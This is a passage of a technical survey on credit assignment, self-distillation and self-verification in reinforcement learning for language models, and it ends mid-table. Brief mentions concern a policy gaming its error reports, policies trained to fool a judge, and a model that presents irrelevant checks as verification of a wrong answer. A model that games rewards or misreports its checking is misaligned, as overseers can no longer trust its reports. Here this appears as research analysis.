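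The same 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% on ALFWorld with VICT, against 72.8% with GRPO. VICT needs no new attempts or trained critic, but someone has to break the checker into its separate tests and confirm that together they give the original verdict. It also doesn't help when the checker only compares a final answer. Li and colleagues note that a link makes an action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that it caused the result.

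In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the policy diagnose its own attempts. After it is given the result, the policy lists its errors, with a type, a step and an exact quotation from that step for each one. A program checks that the quotation appears in the step. The method then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to estimate how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, and uses these estimates to set the penalties. The policy gets no direct reward for reporting fewer errors, which removes an obvious way to cheat.

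FAULT found a usable signal in 95% of ALFWorld groups, against 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO. It did less well at finding the decisive error. The researchers scored it 1 if its largest penalty fell on that step, 1/2 if its second-largest did, and so on. It averaged 0.49, against 0.30 for GiGPO and 0.27 for a random ranking. The decisive step was only another language model's opinion, because nobody reran the attempts to see which change would have made them succeed. The penalties are also based on correlations, so an error type may receive a large penalty because it is a symptom of failure. For example, an agent that is already lost may start repeating its searches.

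### Cheaper clues inside the model

Some methods use information that the trainer already has or can get with little effort. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. A small gap means the model was uncertain which token to choose. A token with a small gap gets up to four times as much credit for a good solution as one with a large gap, and less of the blame for a bad solution.

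This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 6.55 percentage points over GRPO, across five sets of training problems. But the average answer also grew from about 1,200 to 3,300 tokens, and longer answers generally did better, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better credit assignment and how much from longer reasoning. Hesitation is also a weak sign of importance, since a model may hesitate between two words that mean the same thing and be confident about a serious error.

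*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activity in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features that are easier to interpret. *SAEPO* then gives more credit to tokens whose features resemble those in correct solutions. Average accuracy rose by up to 6.63% in mathematics and 5.57% in programming. The method needs both correct and incorrect solutions, so it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

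### Restarting from a located error

A model can also go back to the point where an attempt went wrong and try again from there. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) take a failed solution and ask the model to find its first mistaken step. They keep everything before that step, sample several new continuations and score each final answer. They then use GRPO to compare the continuations and train the model only on the new text. They also still sample ordinary attempts from the beginning of the problem.

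Restarting at the first mistake can help because it leaves fewer steps to get right. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time, so 91% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution. If the model made its first mistake at step 15, a restart from there has six steps left and succeeds 26% of the time, so 9% of groups contain no correct solution. POPE gets a similar effect by supplying the opening of a human solution, whereas this method uses an opening the model wrote itself.

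Samanta and colleagues also prove how much a perfect error finder would help in a simplified version of the method. Let q be the share of the policy's states from which a clearly better action exists. Compared with restarting at random, restarting only from those states reduces the samples needed for an update by a factor of 1/q² and makes the guaranteed improvement 1/q times as large. If q is 10%, an update needs a hundredth as many samples and guarantees ten times the improvement. The sample count excludes the less demanding queries needed to find suitable states.

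Real models find their errors less reliably. New continuations succeeded almost twice as often when the text before the restart was free of mistakes as when it still contained one. Even so, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models that restarted from errors they had located themselves learned two to three times as fast as models trained with GRPO or random restarts, and reached a higher final pass rate.

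### Comparing the results

These gains are hard to rank. Zhang checked how 42 of the papers in the survey reported their experiments. Forty compared their method with one that gives every step in an attempt the same credit, and 39 tested their method without its new credit rule. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 21 gave a figure for the overhead. Ten repeated their training runs to measure uncertainty, while 21 reported no uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in other papers.

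Three of the newer experiments show how much depends on the baseline. All the figures are success rates on ALFWorld:

| Source | Starting model | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 66.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 72.8% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 49.3% | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on diagnoses | 71.6% | 80.6% | 91.0% |

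Two of the papers report GRPO results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that differ by 6.5 points, which is more than either new method gained over GiGPO. In both papers, GiGPO alone achieved most of the new method's improvement over GRPO, and it needs neither a judge nor access to the checker's separate tests.

FAULT first fine-tunes the model on diagnoses by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the last two rows show the effect of this step. The fine-tuning alone raised GRPO's result by 22.3 points, more than half of FAULT's 41.7-point lead over GRPO without it. The fairest comparison is with GiGPO after the same fine-tuning, which FAULT beats by 10.4 points.

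### Why agents are harder than single answers

A mathematics solution is text, so a trainer can return to any point in it and have the model continue from there. But an agent's actions also change things outside the model, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or using up its allowance of requests to a website, and restoring the conversation doesn't undo these changes. Even in a copy of the environment, a reset can take seconds or minutes, so methods that need many continuations from every step soon become impractical.

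An agent also observes only part of its environment. If the documentation it was given is wrong, it may call an outdated function. That call causes the failure, but it may have been the best choice given the information the agent had. A search that finds nothing can also be useful, because it can rule out a false lead. A trainer who judges these actions by their immediate results could discourage reasonable choices and useful exploration.

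An agent's intermediate steps are also harder to check. A line of algebra can be checked against the one before it, but the value of a web search depends on what it returns and how the agent uses it. GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, even though choosing the wrong file to edit can ruin the attempt and a badly formatted progress note may not matter at all.

Long tasks also make it harder to work out which steps earned the score. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 tokens for a hard competition problem. Zhang suggests at one point that the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker over 100 turns than in a single answer, but later says that no such multiplier holds in general. The later statement is more convincing, because the noise depends on how the actions are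 related as well as how many there are.

Better credit should help more as attempts get longer, and FAULT's results partly support this. After the same fine-tuning, FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld and 5.0 on WebShop, but scored 2.7 points lower on shorter question-answering tasks. The tasks differ in ways other than length, and FAULT trained on a more detailed reward for WebShop. Zhang found no paper that systematically tests whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for precise credit on fewer attempts or crude credit on more attempts.

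The evidence for long tasks is also limited. ALFWorld and WebShop are simulators that a trainer can reset at will, and attempts in these experiments last at most 50 steps. Agents that work on software for hours are harder to rerun, but they receive much more information along the way. A failed command usually returns an error message, and a failed test often prints the expected value. An agent trained with GRPO can read these messages during an attempt, but the update uses only the final score.

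## Learning from feedback that says what went wrong

An environment can return a lot of information even when the score is sparse. Suppose a program meant to compute the median sorts its list and always returns a single middle element. The test script gives it a 0, but may also print that the input [1, 2, 3, 4] should have produced 2.5 but produced 3. A programmer reading that line would quickly suspect that the program mishandles lists of even length. GRPO uses only the score, so the printed line would not change its update.

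*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rich feedback" for text that says what went wrong, such as runtime errors, failed tests and written comments from a judge. Its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), relies on in-context learning. A model that has just read an error message can often find the mistake that caused it, so the trainer can use the model with that feedback in its context as the teacher.

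### How self-distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO they are the same model, but only the teacher has the feedback in its prompt.

1. The model attempts a task several times, as in GRPO.
2. The environment returns a result and any feedback for each attempt.
3. The trainer adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the model over its original attempt again. At each position, the model computes how likely every possible next token is now that it has the feedback. It doesn't write a new attempt.
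4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the prompt in step 3 contains that solution. Otherwise it contains the error output. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍before t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍before t₎) )

where x is the task, y is the attempt, f is the feedback and the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The trainer holds the right-hand side fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback, which would also make the two sides agree.

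The method is a policy gradient with a different advantage. For a possible next token a, the advantage is

log [ π(a | x, f, y₍before t₎) ÷ π(a | x, y₍before t₎) ]

This is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Suppose every median program in a group failed, including the one that ignores even-length lists. GRPO would make no update. With SDPO, the model re-scores the program after reading "expected 2.5, got 3". The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

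| Point in the program | Possible next step | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second line | Sort the list | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Third line | Return the middle element | 60% | 10% | −1.79 |
| Third line | Check whether the length is even | 30% | 80% | 0.98 |

Training mostly changes the third line, where the program went wrong, and hardly changes the correct sorting line. It also makes the even-length check more likely, although the model never wrote one. GRPO, by contrast, can only raise or lower the probability of what the model wrote.

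Hübotter and colleagues give a real example with Qwen3-8B. They asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote one that included n, as requested. They then gave it the feedback "Don't include n" and had it re-score its answer, without showing it a corrected function. Its predictions changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range and stayed almost the same elsewhere.

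Re-scoring is fast because the model can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel, instead of generating them one at a time. To save memory, the trainer compares only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

### Results on programming problems

The main test used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages like those on a programming practice site. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs.

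The evaluation used a larger set of hidden tests on these problems, and half of those tests had already provided feedback in training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods had the same access to the tests. Hübotter and colleagues' other comparison, in which the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4's public leaderboard score of 40.5%, means little because Claude had not been trained on the problems with this feedback.

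Some of the gain came from having the feedback and some from applying it to particular tokens. To separate the two, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt and gave every token the same value, as GRPO does. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. Fine-tuning the model on correct programs it wrote after seeing the feedback reached only 42.7%, and required twice as much generation because the model had to write both the original and corrected programs.

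SDPO can also start learning before the first success. The researchers took problems that the model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, and worked on one problem at a time, updating the model after each failed attempt. GRPO would have made no updates before the first success. With SDPO, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed with repeated sampling or in a conversation where it could read its earlier errors.

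### When the environment returns only a score

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO with nothing but right-or-wrong scores. For each failed attempt, the teacher's prompt contained a successful attempt at the same question. The tasks were undergraduate science questions and requests that required choosing the right software tool. The table gives the best accuracy within five hours of training:

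| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO did better in seven of the ten comparisons and led by about 3 points on average. About 70% of that lead comes from a single case, Olmo3-7B on chemistry. Without that case, the lead is about 1 point, so the evidence for SDPO is much weaker when there is no rich feedback.

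The scores carry no more information here than in GRPO. They identify which attempts were right, and the model uses what it has already learned to infer which differences between a right and a wrong attempt mattered. If every attempt fails, there is no correct one to show the teacher, so SDPO has no more to learn from than GRPO does.

### Other sources of the missing information

Several methods train a student towards better-informed predictions, but they get the extra information from different places:

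| Method | What corrects the student | Source of the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model | The stronger model's training |
| SDPO | The same model, with feedback in its prompt | The environment, interpreted with the model's prior knowledge |
| Variational policy distillation | The same model, after training to use feedback | As in SDPO, with scores to correct its interpretation |
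| Self-reflective policy optimisation | The same model, with its own reflection in its prompt | The result of the attempt and the model's prior knowledge |

In on-policy distillation, the subject of the essay by Thinking Machines, a stronger model scores every token of the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines compares this to a strong chess player commenting on each move in a beginner's games. The loss has the same form as SDPO's, with the stronger model's predictions on the right-hand side. The method needs no error message, because the teacher may already know how to solve the task.

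Distillation is limited because the best model in the world has no stronger teacher. Developers partly get around this by training a separate teacher for each domain and then distilling them all into one student. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this recipe. DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. Distillation makes the last stage efficient, but each specialist first has to learn its domain, partly through ordinary reinforcement learning, so the inefficient learning from sparse scores now happens at an earlier stage.

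A better problem-solver is not always a better teacher, either. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) fine-tuned the same student models on 8,100 successful attempts from each of several teachers, using a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks itself, but its attempts produced the weakest students. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best teacher, and remained so after the researchers removed attempts that contained error messages. The ranking might differ if the teachers scored the students' attempts instead of providing their own.

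### Training the teacher to use feedback

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) argues that SDPO never trains its teacher to interpret feedback. The teacher does change, since it shares weights with the student, and Hübotter and colleagues found that it became more accurate during training. But that improvement is a side effect of training the student. If the model tends to misunderstand a certain kind of message, nothing in the SDPO loss penalises that.

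Variational policy distillation alternates between two updates. The first trains the teacher on attempts that the student has already made. For an attempt y with feedback f, it calculates

r = β log [ q(y | x, f) ÷ π(y | x) ]

where q is the teacher's probability for the whole attempt, π is the student's and β is a constant. The update raises r for successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones. If the teacher reads "expected 2.5, got 3" and still considers the faulty program more likely than the student did, r is positive and training pushes it down. The second update is the same as SDPO's and trains the student towards the improved teacher. Both use a single network, and only the prompt differs.

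The scores therefore provide a check on the teacher that SDPO lacks. The check is coarse because each score applies to an entire attempt and cannot confirm that the teacher blamed the right line. Li and colleagues tested the method with messages from automatic checkers, comparisons between attempts, and the model's own critiques. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier self-distillation methods on programming and scientific reasoning. Self-distillation tended to collapse on hard mathematics and when training started from an unprepared base model. Their method delayed the collapse, but reinforcement learning from sparse scores still worked best in these cases.

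### Reflecting and trying again

A model can also write its own feedback. *SRPO*, by Liu, Shi and colleagues, has the model analyse a finished attempt and condense the errors into a short "reflection patch". The model then makes attempts with the patch in its prompt, and these become the targets for distillation. The method uses no outside critic, reward model or larger teacher, so the only new outside information is the result of the attempt and whatever the model observed from the environment along the way.

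Starting from Qwen3-8B, this method reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with 8% of the training compute of a large supervised fine-tuning run. Li and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning, a different baseline from the one used in the work that found poor results for self-distillation in mathematics, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. On ALFWorld, an agent benchmark, self-reflective policy optimisation reached 76.8%, whereas GiGPO reached about 86% with a much smaller model in the experiments on credit assignment. Differences in prompts and training could explain some of that gap, which makes the agent results hard to interpret.

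Other methods test a reflection by acting on it. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model makes an attempt, reflects on the feedback and tries again. Training then teaches it to reproduce successful corrections without the reflection. A wrong diagnosis will usually lead to a second failure, so it is less likely to become a training target. But each correction requires another attempt, which SDPO avoids.

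*R³L* (2026) saves some of that work by retrying from the turn where the problem first appeared. The model writes a diagnosis, then uses it as guidance to produce a new ending from that turn. The training example joins the original opening to the new ending but omits the guidance, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on advice it won't have after deployment.

*MURPHY* (2025), from researchers at Amazon, instead trains a model to use feedback that will still be available after training. It extends GRPO to programming tasks in which the model can run its code, read the errors and revise. If a revision succeeds, part of the reward goes back to the failed program before it, because running that program revealed what needed fixing. This improved single-attempt accuracy by up to 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods of the same kind, with the largest gains on harder problems. Training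 took more computation than with GRPO because it explored several revisions of each program.

The choice between these approaches depends on how people will use the model. If it can always run its code, learning to debug may be as useful as learning to get the program right the first time. SDPO is designed to teach the model to get it right the first time, which matters more when a mistake has serious consequences or can't be undone.

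### When the teacher is wrong

An error message describes a symptom, and a model can misjudge the cause. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero. The model might conclude that the program should return 0 whenever the divisor is zero, which stops the crash but may give the wrong answer. SDPO would train the student towards that fix without running it, so later attempts might expose the mistake only after the model has started to learn it.

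Hübotter and colleagues' measurements suggest that such mistakes are common. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the programming problems on its own and 32.5% when its prompt included the error output from an earlier attempt, so more than two-thirds of its programs failed even with that help. Training on error output alone still raised the student's score to 39.9%, so a teacher's advice can be useful even when the teacher usually can't solve the whole problem.

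Smaller models are worse teachers in SDPO, and its lead over GRPO shrank as the models got smaller. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model, because those advantages come directly from the checker and don't depend on how well the model can use an error message. The same mixture slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model.

The teacher can also drift as the student changes. When the two always shared the latest weights, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher fixed at its initial weights reached 48.8%, and two kinds of slowly changing teacher reached 49.3% and 50.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the teacher stable, and letting it improve added a little more.

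### When the teacher knows too much

A different problem occurs when the teacher is right but has information that the student lacks. Suppose an agent has to find out who designed a bridge. A teacher with the answer in its prompt will favour writing the name immediately over searching, and a student trained towards that choice may learn to guess. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Wu, 2026) identifies this problem in search agents and estimates how reliably the student can recall each relevant fact. If the student can probably recall the fact, the teacher receives it and shows how to use it. Otherwise, the teacher receives only a description of what information is missing, so it favours searching for evidence.

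Hindsight can also lead to poor searches, because a query that looks sensible to someone who knows the answer may not return anything useful to someone who doesn't. *IGSD* (Lian, 2026) runs the teacher's query and the student's query from the same point and compares how much the retrieved documents help with the answer. The student learns from the teacher's query only to the extent that its documents helped more. This is close to the restored-state comparison that gives an unbiased measure of credit, but it requires extra searches during training.

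Long attempts add another difficulty, because the teacher scores each token given everything the student wrote before it. Once a solution has gone wrong, the teacher's later predictions show how to continue or repair it, when it would be better to teach the student to avoid the mistake. *RELAY* (2026) therefore distills only the attempts that scored above their group's average and leaves the worse ones to GRPO. This did better than distilling every attempt, which gave a peak gain of 6.8 points.

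The reason for that improvement is less certain. The gradients from the better and worse attempts pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. If the model were learning something very different from the worse attempts than from the better ones, the gradients would probably differ more, although a small harmful component in the gradients from the worse attempts could still matter over many updates.

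*Distill Until Divergence* (2026) keeps the useful part of a failed attempt. A model reviews the log and looks for the earliest decisive error that the agent never corrected. The student learns from general advice before that turn and from a specific correction at that turn. On later turns, only GRPO's advantage applies. The method depends on finding the right turn, which models often fail to do. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a stronger teacher locates and corrects a web agent's errors. The paper proves that the student's failure rate is at most the sum of three terms: the teacher's errors in locating mistakes, its errors in correcting them, and the student's remaining disagreement with the corrections, which is the only term that better imitation reduces.

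### Losing variety

Training towards an informed prediction can also make a model explore less. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's original program to the teacher's prompt along with the feedback, the teacher tended to stay close to that program. In 30% of cases, its new program produced the same output from the environment as the original, compared with 10% when the original was left out. The trained student's predictions became much less varied, and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. The researchers therefore leave the original program out of the feedback and use it only for re-scoring.

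Even without it, SDPO does little to promote tokens that the student gives a very low probability, because its push on each token is proportional to that probability. In the median example, the student gave the even-length check a probability of 30%, so the feedback could raise it quickly. At one in a million, the direct push would have been negligible, however high the teacher's probability was. Feedback can make up for the lack of a successful attempt, but the student must already give the better step a non-negligible probability.

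SDPO also shortens the model's reasoning. In the science and tool-use experiments, its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Cutting out circular reasoning saves compute, but on harder problems a model may need to abandon one approach and try another. A teacher that has already seen a correct solution has little need to do this, which may be part of why self-distillation struggled with hard mathematics.

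Many tasks also return no explanation of a failure. A mathematics checker usually reports only that an answer is wrong, and a rejected grant application may come back without comments. If no other attempt succeeded, the model has to explain the failure itself, and the feedback gives it no way to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible.

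## Self-verification and when checking is easier than solving

The model could supply some of that missing feedback itself if it can tell good work from bad. Self-verification is a model's assessment of whether its own work is correct. For example, the model might find the mistake in its median program by tracing the code on an even-length list, without running it.

Self-verification differs from confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its own output. A model can be almost certain of a line that is wrong. Self-verification also differs from agreement among several answers. In self-consistency, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the forerunners of today's reasoning training, a model answers a question several times and takes the most common result. If six of eight programs ignore even-length lists, that result will be wrong. An external test, such as a script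 that runs the program, doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Self-verification and external testing can overlap, because a model may choose the test inputs itself and have an interpreter run them.

A model can also present checks as verification when they don't establish that its answer is correct. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, which is 2220. The model answered 222, wrote that it would verify this, and confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, which shows only that 222 is a multiple of 6.

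### What a reliable self-judge could do

A self-judge is the model being trained, or a judge that shares its weights. Its simplest use is to pick the best of several attempts. If a model passes a task 10% of the time, eight attempts include at least one success 57% of the time, and a perfect judge would always find it. An imperfect judge captures only part of that gain. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates attempts of varying quality and a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with that quality. Picking the highest-scoring attempt then gains ρ times as much as picking the actual best. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge captured about half of the possible gain even with 4,096 attempts to choose from.

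A self-judge could also stop bad attempts early. If the first 3,000 tokens of a 30,000-token attempt lock in a hopeless plan, stopping there avoids generating the remaining 90% of the text. But when successes are rare, a good attempt stopped by mistake is hard to replace. At a pass rate of 1%, getting another success takes 100 more attempts on average.

The most ambitious use, and the most demanding for the judge, is to score tasks that have no checker, so that a model could practise writing condolence letters as it now practises mathematics. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* sets three requirements for the judge: its verdicts must be correct, it must take much less compute to run than an attempt, and a policy trained to fool it must not succeed. The paper argues that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three.

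### Four tasks to check

Hopes for self-verification rest on the premise that checking is easier than solving. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, where people recognise a word more easily than they recall it, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A judge can always solve a problem by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between checking and solving lies in how much work the search takes, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out.

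Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. Each row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9, so 27 quick checks and a comparison with the printed clues show whether the grid is right. If 50 cells were empty at the start, there were 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but they still do much more work than the 27 checks. The advantage depends on what is being checked, since confirming that the puzzle has no other solution also requires a search.

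*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that finding a proof means discovering a whole chain of deductions that holds together, while checking one only means testing whether each step is valid. But small errors in checking add up over a long proof. A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps will pass only 13% of correct 200-step proofs. Proofs in ordinary language also skip steps, and filling in a gap marked "clearly" can be as hard as finding the proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

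One failing input shows that a program is wrong, but passing tests gives little evidence about how it handles untested inputs. A function that takes the median of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible inputs. The judge also has to know the right output for each input it tries, which means solving that case of the problem. This is easy for a median but can be very hard for other programs.

Checking can even be harder than producing. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) gives examples from formal grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Producing a valid string by applying the rules is often easy, but for some grammars, deciding whether the rules could produce a given string takes vastly more work. For the most general kind of grammar, no procedure can always decide. Whoever produced the string could make checking easy by recording which rules they applied,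 and a model can help its judge in the same way by showing its working.

A business plan has no exact test. A judge can catch an arithmetic error in the budget, but to know whether customers will pay, it has to forecast the same events as the writer. Selecting plans with such a judge can raise their average quality without guaranteeing that any of them will work, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* says of approximate judges generally. The paper also argues that checking has a larger advantage over solving in creative work, because the creator has to find something both good and new. However, a judge has to know what already exists to recognise that an idea is new.

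Self-verification may also be weak on simple facts. If a model never learned the date of a battle, rereading its guess won't help. *The Future of Facts* cites a test of Qwen-2 that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, but disputes that this holds for facts in general.

### Why accuracy misleads

Even when checking is easier, a judge that is right 90% of the time can be of little use. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts with a pass rate of 10%, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so only half of what it accepts is right. In general,

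share of accepted attempts that are right = p × t ÷ [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the pass rate, t is the share of right attempts the judge accepts, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts it accepts. The table keeps t at 90%:

| Pass rate | False-positive rate | Judge's accuracy | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 98.1% | 91% |
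| 1% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 98.9% | 48% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a judge that rejects everything is 99% accurate. That is more accurate than every judge in the table, but it never accepts a correct solution. The false-positive rate matters most when successes are rare, which is also when a model most needs extra feedback.

Checking twice helps if the judge's mistakes are independent. In that case, requiring two acceptances from the first judge in the table would let through 81% of right attempts and only 1% of wrong ones. But a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again, especially if it shares weights with the model that made the error.

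The same arithmetic changes how to read the results in *Trust, But Verify*. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge their own solutions. A rule scored each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, and that score also served as the correct verdict when the model judged the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its solutions correctly 74.5% of the time on average across five benchmarks, compared with 26.8% for a model trained only to solve problems.

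However, the smallest model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have been right about 75.6% of the time. On AIME 2024, its verdicts were 85.0% accurate, but 97.1% of its solutions were wrong, so rejecting them all would have been more accurate. (The comparison is approximate because the judge also had to separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones.) Much of the improvement at this size may therefore come from learning to reject more. The evidence of skill is better on MATH500, where the model solved 54.6% of the problems and 75.9% of its verdicts were right. The 7-billion-parameter version was also more accurate on average than blanket rejection, at 69.2% compared with 57.1%. Training the models to check answers hardly changed the share of problems they solved, which rose from 24.0% to 24.4% in the smallest model and from 41.7% to 42.9% in the largest.

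Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, use a measure that blanket rejection can't inflate. They take the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, which is zero if either is zero. Their outside truth is again a known final answer, but their judge writes no critique. After each solution, they read off the probability that the model gives to a token it would otherwise never use. Training fits this score to the answer checker's verdict:

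score = 0.1 × (log probability + 23)

A probability of about one in 10 billion gives a score of 0, and one of about two in a million gives 1. The token stays so unlikely that it barely interferes with the model's writing, and the check takes at most one extra token. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmonic mean rose from 49.2% with GRPO to 79.6%, while solving accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.7%. The check is closer to trained confidence than to working through a solution. Its acceptances are also less reliable when correct solutions are rare. The model solved 15.4% of attempts on AIME 2024, so if a judge were 80% accurate on both right and wrong solutions, only about 42% of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

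### Does learning to solve teach checking?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check solutions, which would make separate training in checking unnecessary. They used three Qwen2.5 models, training one copy of each with GRPO to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions, for 1,000 steps each. Known final answers served as the ground truth for both.

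The second copy still wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for correct verdicts on them. Chen and colleagues gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so rejecting everything would have earned only half the reward. They also dropped problems on which every solution was wrong. In the table, the solving score is the average over six benchmarks, and the checking score is accuracy in judging solutions written by another model.

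| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it better at checking solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but training on solving improved the largest model's checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training on checking did. The separation between the two skills may therefore shrink as models get larger, but they tested no larger models.

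More surprisingly, training in checking alone produced about the same solving accuracy as training in solving. The largest model's answers also averaged 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. Judging a solution often requires working through the problem, so the two kinds of practice may overlap. In another test, a stronger model inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often. The even split of right and wrong solutions may also have helped, since judging them gives a more informative reward than attempting a problem the model almost always fails.

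But the solving-only runs may have been a weak baseline. The largest model scored 70.9% on MATH500 after training to solve, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model before any such training. The two evaluations used different settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Training to check also takes extra computation, because the model must write verdicts as well as solutions. Alternating between training to solve and training to check gave the best results, with average solving accuracy higher than after solving-only training by 2.5 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the middle one and 1.4 in the largest.

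### Learning to find the error

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses full reference solutions, along with final answers, as ground truth to train a judge that can locate errors. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution may find it when it also sees a correct one. The teacher is a judge with the reference solution in its prompt, and the student is a copy without the reference that learns to give the same verdict and explanation. This is close to the self-distillation in SDPO, except that the student learns to criticise solutions rather than write them.

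They tested the judge in a loop. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the judge accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the model had solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, but at least once, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice the result with an untrained judge. The gains were larger on science questions:

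| Judge | Never solved before | Sometimes solved before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
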